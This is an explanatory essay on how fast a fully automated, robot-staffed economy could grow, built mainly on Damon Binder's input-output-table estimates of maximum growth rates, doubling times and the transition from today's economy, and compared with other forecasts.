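# From ordinary growth to rapid AI-driven industrial growth: how the transition would run and which hidden bottlenecks could slow it

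## Why does the economy grow slowly now, and what would robotic labour change?

The economies of rich countries have long grown at roughly 2 to 3 percent a year, so the amount of goods and services they produce doubles every few decades. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence could end that pattern if production is fully automated, meaning that machines can do every task people now do, at a competitive cost. Robots could then make more robots and build more factories, and physical output might double in a year or two.

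In 2026, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tried to quantify this using official US industry statistics. He published a four-part series and a shorter essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from the premise that labour has always been the constraint on physical production, because factories can't make workers, however cheap tools become.

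### Labour as the limit

A country needs workers and capital goods to produce anything. Capital goods are durable things used to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and vehicles. A country can add to them by investing part of its output instead of consuming it, but it cannot add workers that way. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, builds on this difference. Capital accumulates along with output but labour does not, and whichever is scarcer limits output.

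Suppose an economy has 100 workers, machines worth 300 and a yearly output worth 100. Its people save 20 percent of output and invest it in new machines. That adds 20 a year, while 5 percent of the existing machines, worth 15, wear out, so the stock grows by 5. If the stock doubled to 600 with the same 100 workers, each worker would have more equipment, but the added machines would raise output less than the first ones did. On a common textbook assumption (capital earns a third of all income), output would rise only to 126. Savings of 25 would no longer cover wear of 30, so the stock would shrink until it settled at about 460, with output at about 115. Growth would then stop. A higher savings rate would raise the level of output at which growth stops, but would not keep it going indefinitely.

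Rich countries avoid this halt because technology keeps increasing what each worker can do. If each worker can do next year what 1.02 workers do now, there is enough labour to run 2 percent more machines, so capital and output can both grow by 2 percent without lowering the return on each machine. Trammell and Korinek put this kind of progress at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Population growth adds a little to economic growth as well.

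### Capital that can do the work

Suppose that the "machines" in the example come to include robots that work as well as people. Doubling the stock from 300 to 600 now doubles the workforce too. Output goes to 200, savings to 40 and wear to 30, and the stock keeps growing at the same percentage rate however large it gets. One equation describes such an economy:

g = s/v − d

Here g is the growth rate and s is the savings rate, the share of output that people invest instead of consuming. The capital-output ratio, v, is the value of the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Trammell and Korinek write A in place of 1/v and interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

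With the numbers above, growth is 0.20/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year, which is no faster than today. Automation on its own therefore removes the ceiling, but the speed of growth depends on the other terms, above all the savings rate. Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. They have little reason to save more while additional factories would stand empty for lack of workers. Once robots can staff them, the thousandth factory earns as much as the first. At a savings rate of 80 percent, the same economy grows at 22 percent a year. If it also runs its plants for longer hours, so that half as much capital yields the same output, it grows at 48 percent.

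Theory does not settle whether people would save that much. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher return on capital can raise or lower the savings rate. They also cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages, and full automation would shift income towards owners of capital.

The rates 0.22 and 0.48 are continuous growth rates, meaning that output compounds at every instant rather than once a year. Output doubles in 0.69/g years, where g is the growth rate and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is 35 years at 0.02 per year, about three years at 0.22, and 1.1 years at 0.61. The distinction between continuous and annual growth hardly matters at today's rates, but it does at high ones. Philip Trammell gave an example in an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. An economy that grows 30 percent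 each year for 25 years ends up about 700 times larger, while one that grows at a continuous rate of 0.30 ends up about 1,800 times larger.

### Input-output tables

The equation treats all capital as one substance. A real economy cannot build a power station out of surplus hairdressing, and how fast it can copy itself depends on what each industry needs from the others. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, hold that information. Here is an invented one for three industries:

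| For $100 of its own output, the industry | Electricity | Steel | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys electricity for | $5 | $15 | $5 |
| buys steel for | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| buys machine parts for | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| must own machines worth | $300 | $200 | $100 |

Each column lists the fixed inputs and capital that an industry needs to produce $100 of output. What remains of the $100 after paying for inputs goes to wages, owners and taxes. Suppose that customers want $100 of machinery a year. The machine builders' column lists $5 of electricity, but the steelworks need electricity too, the power stations need machine parts, and those parts need steel. When all these indirect needs are included, the economy has to produce $113 of machinery, $25 of steel and $10 of electricity, about twice the electricity listed in the machine builders' column. To produce this much each year, the three industries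 must own about $193 of machines. At $100 of deliveries a year, copying those machines would take nearly two years, even if nothing wore out.

According to Trammell, the Physiocrats, a school of economists in eighteenth-century France, drew up the first known tables of this sort. Wassily Leontief developed the modern method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the method to work out how quickly industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union.

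Every five years the Census Bureau asks US businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into today's US tables. The latest detailed set covers 2017 and about 400 industries, and companion tables give the equipment and buildings that industries hold. The entries are in dollars rather than units like tons and kilowatt-hours because, as Binder explains in the first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nobody can realistically track the millions of separate products. A recipe worked out this way is an average over everything an industry makes, and it is rigid, so machine builders in the model keep buying the same amount of steel even if its price rises. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such recipes to compute an economy's maximum growth rate, the fastest steady growth it can sustain. Binder calculates this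 rate for a fully automated economy.

### Physical output and GDP

That figure measures physical output, meaning how many machines, tons and kilowatt-hours the economy produces. Most forecasts instead cover gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP is GDP with price changes taken out, and its growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) contains an example in which a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, so a 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to real GDP.

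Real GDP growth weights the growth of each good by its share of spending, so it can slow even while factory output keeps growing rapidly. Suppose that machine-made goods take 10 percent of spending and grow by 70 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Real GDP then grows by 7.9 percent. As machine-made goods get cheaper and people have enough of them, spending shifts to other things until the share of machine-made goods falls to 2 percent. Their output still grows by 70 percent a year, but real GDP now grows by only 2.4 percent.

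This has already happened to some extent in computing. By 2017 smartphones had thousands of times the processing power of the largest computers of the 1960s. Yet the economist Martin Feldstein observed that year that the telecoms sector's share of GDP had hardly changed, according to Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) puts spending on AI computing at about $250 billion a year, while US computing capacity for AI more than triples every year, growing much faster than the spending. In the 1990s, government statisticians were weighting quantities by the prices of one fixed base year, and as computers became radically cheaper, the growth figures came to depend on which year they picked. The remedy was chain-weighting, which in effect makes every year a base year, according to a 1995 article quoted by a commenter under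 the essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean*.

Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity", because chain-weighted growth depends on the order in which goods grow. He imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and identical again, atom for atom, in 2025. In one of them, the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Goods have different spending shares while they are growing in the two countries, so the countries record different growth over the whole period. Trammell says that a suitable order of events could make measured growth any number. The order would not matter if everyone had the same unchanging tastes and divided their budget in the same proportions whether rich or poor, but that is plainly false. His interviewer, Anson Ho, objected that this is partly a matter of words, since physicists also work with quantities that depend on the path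 taken. That seems fair, but the practical difficulty remains.

New products can also lower real GDP growth, even when they make people better off. In another of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. People are better off because they have string quartets and just as much food as before, but real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. An economy full of self-replicating robots could introduce many such slow-growing products, so Trammell thinks there is a real possibility that output could explode without GDP doing the same.

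Binder avoids all this by not converting to GDP. He reasons that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its price. The choice of weights also doesn't affect average growth at the maximum growth rate, because every industry then expands at the same pace. When the mix of industries is still changing, however, robots may multiply many times over while electricity supply only doubles, so one has to look at each industry separately.

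### What forecasters expect

Expectations of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by more than a factor of ten. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 percent to US GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years, and AI progress since then has made it more a record of past expectations than a current forecast. A Goldman Sachs study estimated that AI would add 7 percent to world GDP over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses that study for one of its scenarios.

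The best recent evidence on what economists think comes from the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, based on a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to a summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the survey, the respondents were 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 ordinary Americans. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the usual medium-run official and private forecasts and 1.7 percent in the long-run ones. If AI improves extremely fast up to 2030, the respondents forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on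 AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

Other researchers consider growth of 30 percent or more a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century. They describe two earlier studies. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, growth rises from 4.3 percent to on the order of 40 percent a year once machines do most jobs. In 2021, Tom Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Trammell gives an even chance that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, partly because something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, might limit GDP permanently.

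Binder thinks the economists' low numbers reflect an unstated prediction that full automation will not happen. That explains part of the gap. Even in the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks but not all, and the tasks that resist automation could hold back the rest. The respondents were also forecasting GDP, which may rise far less than physical output. Still, a forecast of 3.5 percent growth in a world of very capable AI suggests that many economists expect strong constraints on growth even when they assume most of the technology exists.

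In late 2026, machines are still a long way from full automation. Binder writes that current AI systems are "not close to AGI". About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, but that total includes machines that repeat a fixed routine. General-purpose robots are mostly used for entertainment, data collection and research, which took more than 60 percent of robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the research firm Counterpoint in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The robot maker Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56 percent of trials at chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. Prices are falling quickly, and the average humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree cost 72 percent less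 in 2025 than in 2023, but JPMorgan's analysts put a machine fit for supply-chain work at about $120,000, as The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer* reports. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, roughly one every 50 seconds, and according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* it did no other task during that time. Renault, which runs 11,000 conventional robots, plans to have ten humanoids working by the end of the year.

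## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

How fast a fully automated economy can grow depends on how much output its industries have left after supplying each other, and on how many machines and buildings they need to produce it.

### From a balance to a growth rate

Suppose that people consume nothing and the economy doesn't trade with anyone. Everything it produces in a year then has one of three uses:

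output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

Intermediate inputs are goods that industries use up in production, like the steel in a car. One such line holds for every product, so an economy with hundreds of industries has hundreds of lines, and it helps to write them in symbols. The list of yearly outputs is x. The table A holds the intermediate inputs that each industry needs per unit of output, B holds the capital goods it must own per unit of yearly output, and D holds the replacements it needs each year. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the economy must add new capital of gBx a year, and the balance becomes

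(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after a year of running and repairing the economy. The right side is the capital needed to expand everything at the rate g. This is an eigenvalue problem. Both g and the mix of outputs x are unknown, and only certain rates allow a mix that satisfies all the equations at once. If every industry needs every other, directly or through its suppliers, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one mix has positive output in every industry. This mix is the maximum-growth composition, and its g is the maximum growth rate. It excludes consumer goods that no industry needs as inputs.

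An economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand:

| Per unit of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| uses up materials | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| uses up machines, as parts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| must own machines | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Nothing wears out here. With x₁ for materials and x₂ for machines, the two lines are

0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂ = 0

−0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ = g(1.0x₁ + 0.5x₂)

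The first line gives x₂ = 2x₁, or two units of machines for every unit of materials. If the industries produce 1 unit of materials and 2 of machines, the materials industry uses 0.2 of its own product and the machine industry uses the other 0.8. Of the 2 new machines, 0.3 are used as parts in production and 1.7 are left over. The two industries already own 2 machines between them, so adding 1.7 gives g = 1.7/2 = 0.85. Output doubles about every ten months.

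Other mixes do worse. If the economy makes one machine per unit of materials, 0.4 units of materials go unused, and 0.8 new machines join a stock of 1.5, so growth is only 0.53. If it tries to make three machines per unit of materials, it needs 1.4 units of materials for every unit it makes. Growth at the best mix also depends on wear and working hours. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, 0.2 of the 1.7 spare machines would replace them, and growth would fall to 0.75. If there were no wear and both industries ran their machines for twice as many hours, they would need half as many machines for the same output, and growth would double to 1.70.

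Official tables are in dollars, but this doesn't affect the calculated growth rate when each sector makes a uniform good. If the price of a machine doubled, the value of machine output, the machine stock and additions to that stock would all double, so growth would still be 0.85. Only the shares measured in money would change, from 1:2 to 1:4. Dollar figures can mislead when a sector combines different products. A dollar of "machinery" may represent lathes or lawnmowers, so a surplus of lawnmowers can hide a shortage of lathes.

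Calculations with real data show why the capital table matters. In *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) condensed US tables for four years between 1919 and 1947 into nine industries. They found that output could multiply by a factor of 1.92 to 2.39 a year, and called such rates unreasonably high because the tables recorded neither labour nor capital. For example, the tables counted the ore and coal used to make steel, but not the steelworks. In *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, Vienneau (2014) did a similar calculation with 2001 data, setting wages to zero and again leaving out machines and buildings. He got growth rates of 107 percent a year for the United States, 145 percent for Peru and 9 percent for Bulgaria.

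Errors in the tables also matter. Hamburger and his co-authors cite an earlier proof that small changes in the entries can greatly change the best mix of industries. Kogelschatz's *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption* finds that the growth rate's sensitivity to errors depends heavily on how much people consume.

### The US figures

*The AI Industrial Explosion* fills the gap in the 1966 calculation. Binder uses 398 sectors from the 2017 US tables and the companion tables on capital, which distinguish about 60 types of equipment and buildings. Equipment typically wears out at 10 to 20 percent a year and buildings at 2 to 4 percent. He adds roads, water systems and public electric utilities, which private industry relies on but does not own, raising the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

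The capital data are much coarser than the data on what industries buy. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so the calculation gives each of the 398 sectors the capital-output ratio of its broad industry.

The capital needed per unit of output also depends on how intensively plants use their equipment. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce under different conditions, and Binder uses the answers to calculate four maximum growth rates. If labour costs nothing, the rate at today's actual hours is 0.61 per year, so output doubles in 1.1 years. If plants use all their machines during their existing shifts, the rate is 0.77. Emergency utilisation gives 0.85 (the match with the two-industry example is a coincidence). Running every plant nonstop, 168 hours a week, gives 1.38, so output doubles every six months.

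In ordinary annual terms, 0.61 is growth of 84 percent. Vienneau's figure is higher, at 107 percent, even though his method lowers it by assuming that every input takes a full year to yield any output.

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between emergency utilisation and the 168-hour week. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The upper end looks hard to reach in construction, where he starts from a 40-hour week, because cranes and excavators would have to work more than four times as long as they do now, including at night and in bad weather. He also assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however long it runs, but this makes little difference. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the 168-hour rate about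 0.09 lower.

All these rates also assume that people reinvest everything and that new capital works as soon as it is finished, so an actual economy would grow more slowly. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show how much output is available for building more capacity but not whether anyone will use it that way.

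### What robots and computing cost

Robots and computers cost money, so Binder adds them to the tables as two further industries. His central case assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If its work is worth $30 an hour and it runs round the clock, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. For the tables, he assumes that one body replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so an industry needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for each dollar it used to spend on physical labour in a year. He blends the recipes of existing industries to get the one for robot bodies: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. For the factory that assembles them, he uses the capital needs of a car plant.

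Replacing any worker, physical or not, also requires computing. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 times that and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. Since a server can run all year, while people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours, one server can replace about 130 workers. Industries buy this computing as a service from data centres, which own the servers.

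With both costs included, the maximum growth rates per year are as follows, with doubling times in brackets:

| How plants run | Central costs | Ten times the central costs |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full use of existing shifts | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency utilisation | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| All 168 hours a week | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

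At the central cost estimates, paying for robots and computing slows growth by less than a tenth, because the machines that replace workers are cheap compared with the factories they work in. By Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in their cost would cut growth by about 40 percent, which makes it hard to accept the claim in his August essay that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Even then, the economy would double in about two years. Some caution about costs is still warranted, since JPMorgan's analysts put the price of a machine fit for supply-chain work at $120,000, already four times the central estimate.

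Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match a human brain spans a factor of ten thousand. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* cautions that demand for computing hardware could push its price up, although better technology would probably lower it substantially. At the rental prices Binder uses, computing costs about $1,100 a year per replaced worker. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computing, the bill would be about $110,000, and employers would keep the person at $70,000. Full automation, by definition, requires machines to do the work at a competitive cost, so very expensive computing would delay full automation until prices fell, rather than slow the growth of a fully automated economy.

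### What the fastest-growing economy would make

The calculation also gives the mix of industries that could sustain the maximum rate. At central costs, *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares it with today's US economy:

| Sector | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
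| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six existing sectors in the table make up about a tenth of output today but would make up more than three-fifths in a fully automated economy. Machinery grows the most because every industry needs it, including the machinery industry. Robots make up very little of the total because each one pays for itself quickly. The shares are in today's dollars, and Binder warns against taking them too literally because prices would change as the economy rebalanced.

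The recipes behind this mix come from an economy with human workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives the example of a mining company that buys lunch for its workers, which the tables record as an input to ore. The company may also need offices for its managers and trucks with driver cabs. Keeping the 2017 recipes fixed makes the estimate too low, because it includes these inputs even though a robot economy wouldn't need them.

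Hamburger and colleagues tested how much a choice of recipes can matter by letting each of their nine industries use whichever recipe from 1919, 1929, 1939 or 1947 suited growth best. The yearly growth factor rose to 3.09, compared with 2.39 for the best single year. They considered these results particularly vulnerable because industry definitions and the quality of goods had changed between those years. Still, an economy that can choose among recipes can never grow more slowly than one limited to a single set of them.

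It is less clear whether assuming constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, makes the estimate too high or too low. Machinery's share of the economy would grow about sixteenfold, and the calculation assumes that the new machine factories would be as productive as today's. Binder thinks larger volumes would bring efficiencies the estimate ignores, which is plausible for robots and machine tools that factories now make in small numbers. But mining and oil extraction become more expensive as the best deposits run out.

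A model by Trammell and Korinek helps to judge how much a fixed resource would limit growth. It assumes that machines can do all the labour and that land, or some other natural resource, is in fixed supply and receives 5 percent of income. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1 percent a year yields growth of 20 percent a year. In today's economy, where labour is the fixed input and capital earns a third of income, the same progress yields growth of 1.5 percent. Without technological progress, growth would eventually stop.

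Binder assumes no progress beyond automation that could offset this drag, but the drag builds up slowly. In this model, doubling the machines raises output by a factor of 1.93 instead of 2. After ten doublings, when the economy has about a thousand times as many machines, each one still produces about 70 percent of what it did at the start. Constant returns are therefore a good approximation for the first few doublings if machines can partly make up for scarce land or minerals, as the model assumes. An input that nothing can replace would stop growth much sooner.

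### Other countries

To test whether the United States has unusually favourable recipes, Binder repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with 45 sectors and free labour. Annual growth rates for 16 of them range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54, or doubling in 1.3 years. He sets aside Ireland (1.14), where multinationals book profits that inflate output relative to the capital located there, and the United Kingdom (0.92), where he doubts the capital data.

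The United States comes out at 0.54 instead of 0.61, which Binder attributes to the coarser sectors. Germany ranks last, which is surprising for a country known for its machine builders. Vienneau's figures, which include no machines or buildings, also put Germany well below France, at 77 percent against 110. So the way German statisticians value capital can't fully explain Germany's low figure, and at least part of it must come from what industries buy from each other. The choice of country changes the doubling time by less than a year.

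China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing from the OECD comparison. Vienneau puts its rate at 54 percent, half that of the US, but his data are from 2001, when Chinese industry was very different.

Each calculation also treats its country as a closed economy. A machine tool that an American factory imported in 2017 counts as though another American factory had made it, using American methods. This causes no error for the world as a whole, which has no outside trade. For a single country, the error could go either way. The calculation may be too pessimistic because it ignores the country's ability to buy machines from whoever makes them best. But for industries that a country barely has, the recipes come from the few firms there, and they may be a poor guide to what the whole industry would need.

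### Estimates by other methods

Binder points out that other estimates that assume full automation also give doubling times of about a year. This agreement supports his result less than it appears to.

The oldest of them is Robin Hanson's 2001 model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts growth after automation at 45 percent a year, so that output doubles every 18 months. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Labour initially accounts for 25 percent of output, computers for 2 percent and all other capital for 50 percent. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous decline of 35 percent a year. When computers become able to do people's jobs, they take over labour's 25 percent, and the growth rate becomes

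(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 0.45

Nearly all of this growth comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stopped falling, the same formula would give 0.01/0.23, or about 4 percent a year, roughly the growth rate before full automation. In Binder's calculation, technology is fixed and growth comes entirely from machines making more machines. The two models give similar rates for almost opposite reasons, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

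Hanson's result also depends strongly on the shares he picks. Raising them by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. If customers still want some services only from people, and human labour keeps a 5 percent share of output, the doubling time rises to 27 months. In his model, as in Binder's headline rates, new capital starts producing immediately. The model also ignores wear on capital.

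A more recent estimate comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the organisation Forethought. It uses two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots and similar machines, rather than total output, could double at first with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control them.

The first method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. If each new factory immediately began helping to build more, the doubling time would be closer to 1.4 years. The extra cost of building factories faster and the cost of the robots would lengthen this time, while running automated plants day and night would shorten it. Better management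 by AI might also shorten it by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, the estimated doubling time is about a year or less.

The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six ordinary labourers earning $40,000 a year each, partly because it can work around the clock. It would earn back its price in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is spread over many years of production. If the number of robots had to double within months, new factories would have to earn back their cost almost immediately. Accounting for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and using cheap AI labour to build the robots lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first.

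Their estimate of "about one year" is less precise than it sounds. The appendix ends with an initial doubling time on the order of "a few years", and they describe the whole note as rough. Their first method also includes a gain from better management that Binder leaves out. Without that gain, their estimate would be closer to two years than to one. The method is also not independent of Binder's work, since they credit the idea to him and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did much of the early work on Binder's project.

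## How long would the shift from today's economy take?

The growth rates in the previous section apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, while today's economy makes mostly services and consumer goods. In the second part of his series, Binder estimates how long the shift would take if full automation arrived today. He starts with a one-equation model, then uses one with 71 sectors.

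### Starting from a small seed

Suppose that investors set up a group of automated factories that build more automated factories. The group reinvests everything it produces, so on its own it would grow at the maximum rate g. The rest of the economy also gives it a fixed share f of GDP each year, as machines, materials and construction work. With K for the group's capital and Y for today's GDP, capital grows by

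dK/dt = gK + fY

If the group starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

It can produce as much as today's whole economy once K reaches kY, where k is the capital-output ratio (the v in the earlier equation g = s/v − d). Solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gk/f)/g

Private investment in the United States is about 18 percent of GDP, and about 13 percent of GDP goes into physical things such as buildings, equipment and housing. Binder takes 13 percent as a rough upper limit for f, because the automated factories would have little use for the rest of what the economy makes. With f = 0.13, g = 0.6 and k = 3, which is close to today's US ratio, T is about 4.5 years. If the group receives only a thousandth of GDP, T is about 12.5 years.

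So a seed 130 times smaller adds only eight years, because the group builds most of its capital itself. If GDP is 100, the group with the larger seed owns capital worth 18 after one year, 50 after two, 109 after three and 217 after four, on its way to 300. Outsiders contribute only 58 of that 300. A smaller seed needs more doublings to reach the same size, but each doubling takes only 1.2 years, so halving the seed adds about a year. The growth rate matters far more because it sets the length of every doubling. At g = 0.3, the times for the two seeds rise to about 7 and 23 years.

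Setting k at 3 probably overstates the wait. A group that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting everything must make 0.6 units of new capital a year for each unit it owns, whereas k = 3 implies an output of only a third of a unit. If the new capital counts as output, the group's output matches GDP after about 3.6 years. Other assumptions understate the wait. The model treats the old economy as constant, but it would shrink if the whole 13 percent went to the new factories, because nothing would replace its worn-out buildings and equipment. The model also assumes that outsiders can deliver exactly the machines the factories need from the first day. Today's economy makes few of those machines, which is why Binder needs the larger model.

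### The planner's model

Binder imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capital to build in each sector. The planner may leave plants idle but can't get more out of a sector than its machines and buildings can produce. For every product, the balance from the previous section also applies, now with consumption included:

new capital ≤ output − intermediate inputs − replacement of worn-out capital − consumption

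Consumption of every product stays at today's level, so living standards don't change. Net exports also stay the same, so any additional machine tool has to come from an American factory. Capital can't move between sectors, so a hospital can't become a steelworks. Within these limits, the planner tries to accumulate as much capital as possible in the proportions of the maximum-growth composition.

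The two-industry economy from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that it makes 100 units of materials and 20 machines a year, and that people consume 72 units of the materials. The two industries use up the other 28. Of the 20 machines, 12 become parts and 8 join a stock of 110, so capital grows by only about 7 percent a year, although the same recipes allow a rate of 0.85 at the best mix. If consumption stays at 72 and each new machine goes where it is most useful, output develops as follows:

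| Year | Materials per year | Machines per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 106 | 33 |
| 2 | 121 | 62 |
| 3 | 156 | 131 |
| 4 | 236 | 293 |
| 5 | 425 | 670 |
| 6 | 867 | 1,554 |

At the start, the 8 new machines a year are split evenly between the two industries. Four raise machine output by 8, or 40 percent. The other four raise materials output by only 4 percent, because the materials industry is much larger and needs twice as much capital per unit. Machine output therefore doubles after 1.3 years and materials output after 3.7 years. After that, consumption is a small part of the total and nearly everything goes into growth. Materials output doubles again in 1.3 years and a third time in one year, close to the 0.8-year doubling time at the maximum growth rate.

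Over a long enough period, the best plan for an economy depends little on which goods the planner wants in the end. Whether the goal is shoes or electricity, the best plan is to move quickly to the mix of industries that grows fastest, stay close to it for most of the time, and switch to the desired goods only near the end. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow explained this result, known as the turnpike theorem, in 1958. It resembles the way a driver travelling between two distant villages goes out of her way to reach a motorway. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the theorem in a footnote to justify treating the maximum growth rate as the long-run rate whatever mix an economy starts with. The theorem requires a long period, so a government that wanted as many drones as possible within a year would have little reason to begin by building machine-tool works.

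### Why power takes longer than machinery

Since the sectors grow at such different speeds, no single date marks the doubling of the economy. Binder uses the output of utilities, the companies that supply electricity, gas and water, because everything needs energy to produce. These are his results with full reinvestment and no construction lags, in years from the start:

| | Twice today's utilities output | Four times | Eight times |
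|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at central costs, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Central costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With free labour, the first doubling takes 4.1 years, the second 1.7 and the third 1.4. At the maximum growth rate it would take 1.2 years. (The maximum rates are 5 to 10 percent lower in the 71-sector model than in the detailed one.)

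Paying for robots and computing hardly changes how long the first doubling takes, but running every plant around the clock shortens it by almost two years. Part of that gain probably comes at the start. In the data behind *The AI Industrial Explosion*, utilities run at 73 percent of their capacity, so they could supply up to 37 percent more without new power stations, provided they had the fuel and customers wanted power at all hours.

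Machinery and primary metals double within months in all three cases, and construction takes somewhat longer. Machinery is only about 1 percent of output at the start, so doubling it takes a modest amount of new capital. Utilities are harder to expand because they are already a large part of the economy, and households will keep using much of what they supply. Power also needs an unusual amount of capital. Binder puts the capital behind today's electricity mix at 7.6 times its yearly output, so a power company would have to spend more than seven years of revenue on new plant to double its size.

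For someone who worries about a country suddenly producing many more weapons or robots, the relevant measure is machinery, which could double in months. Utilities are a better guide to when the whole economy has become much larger.

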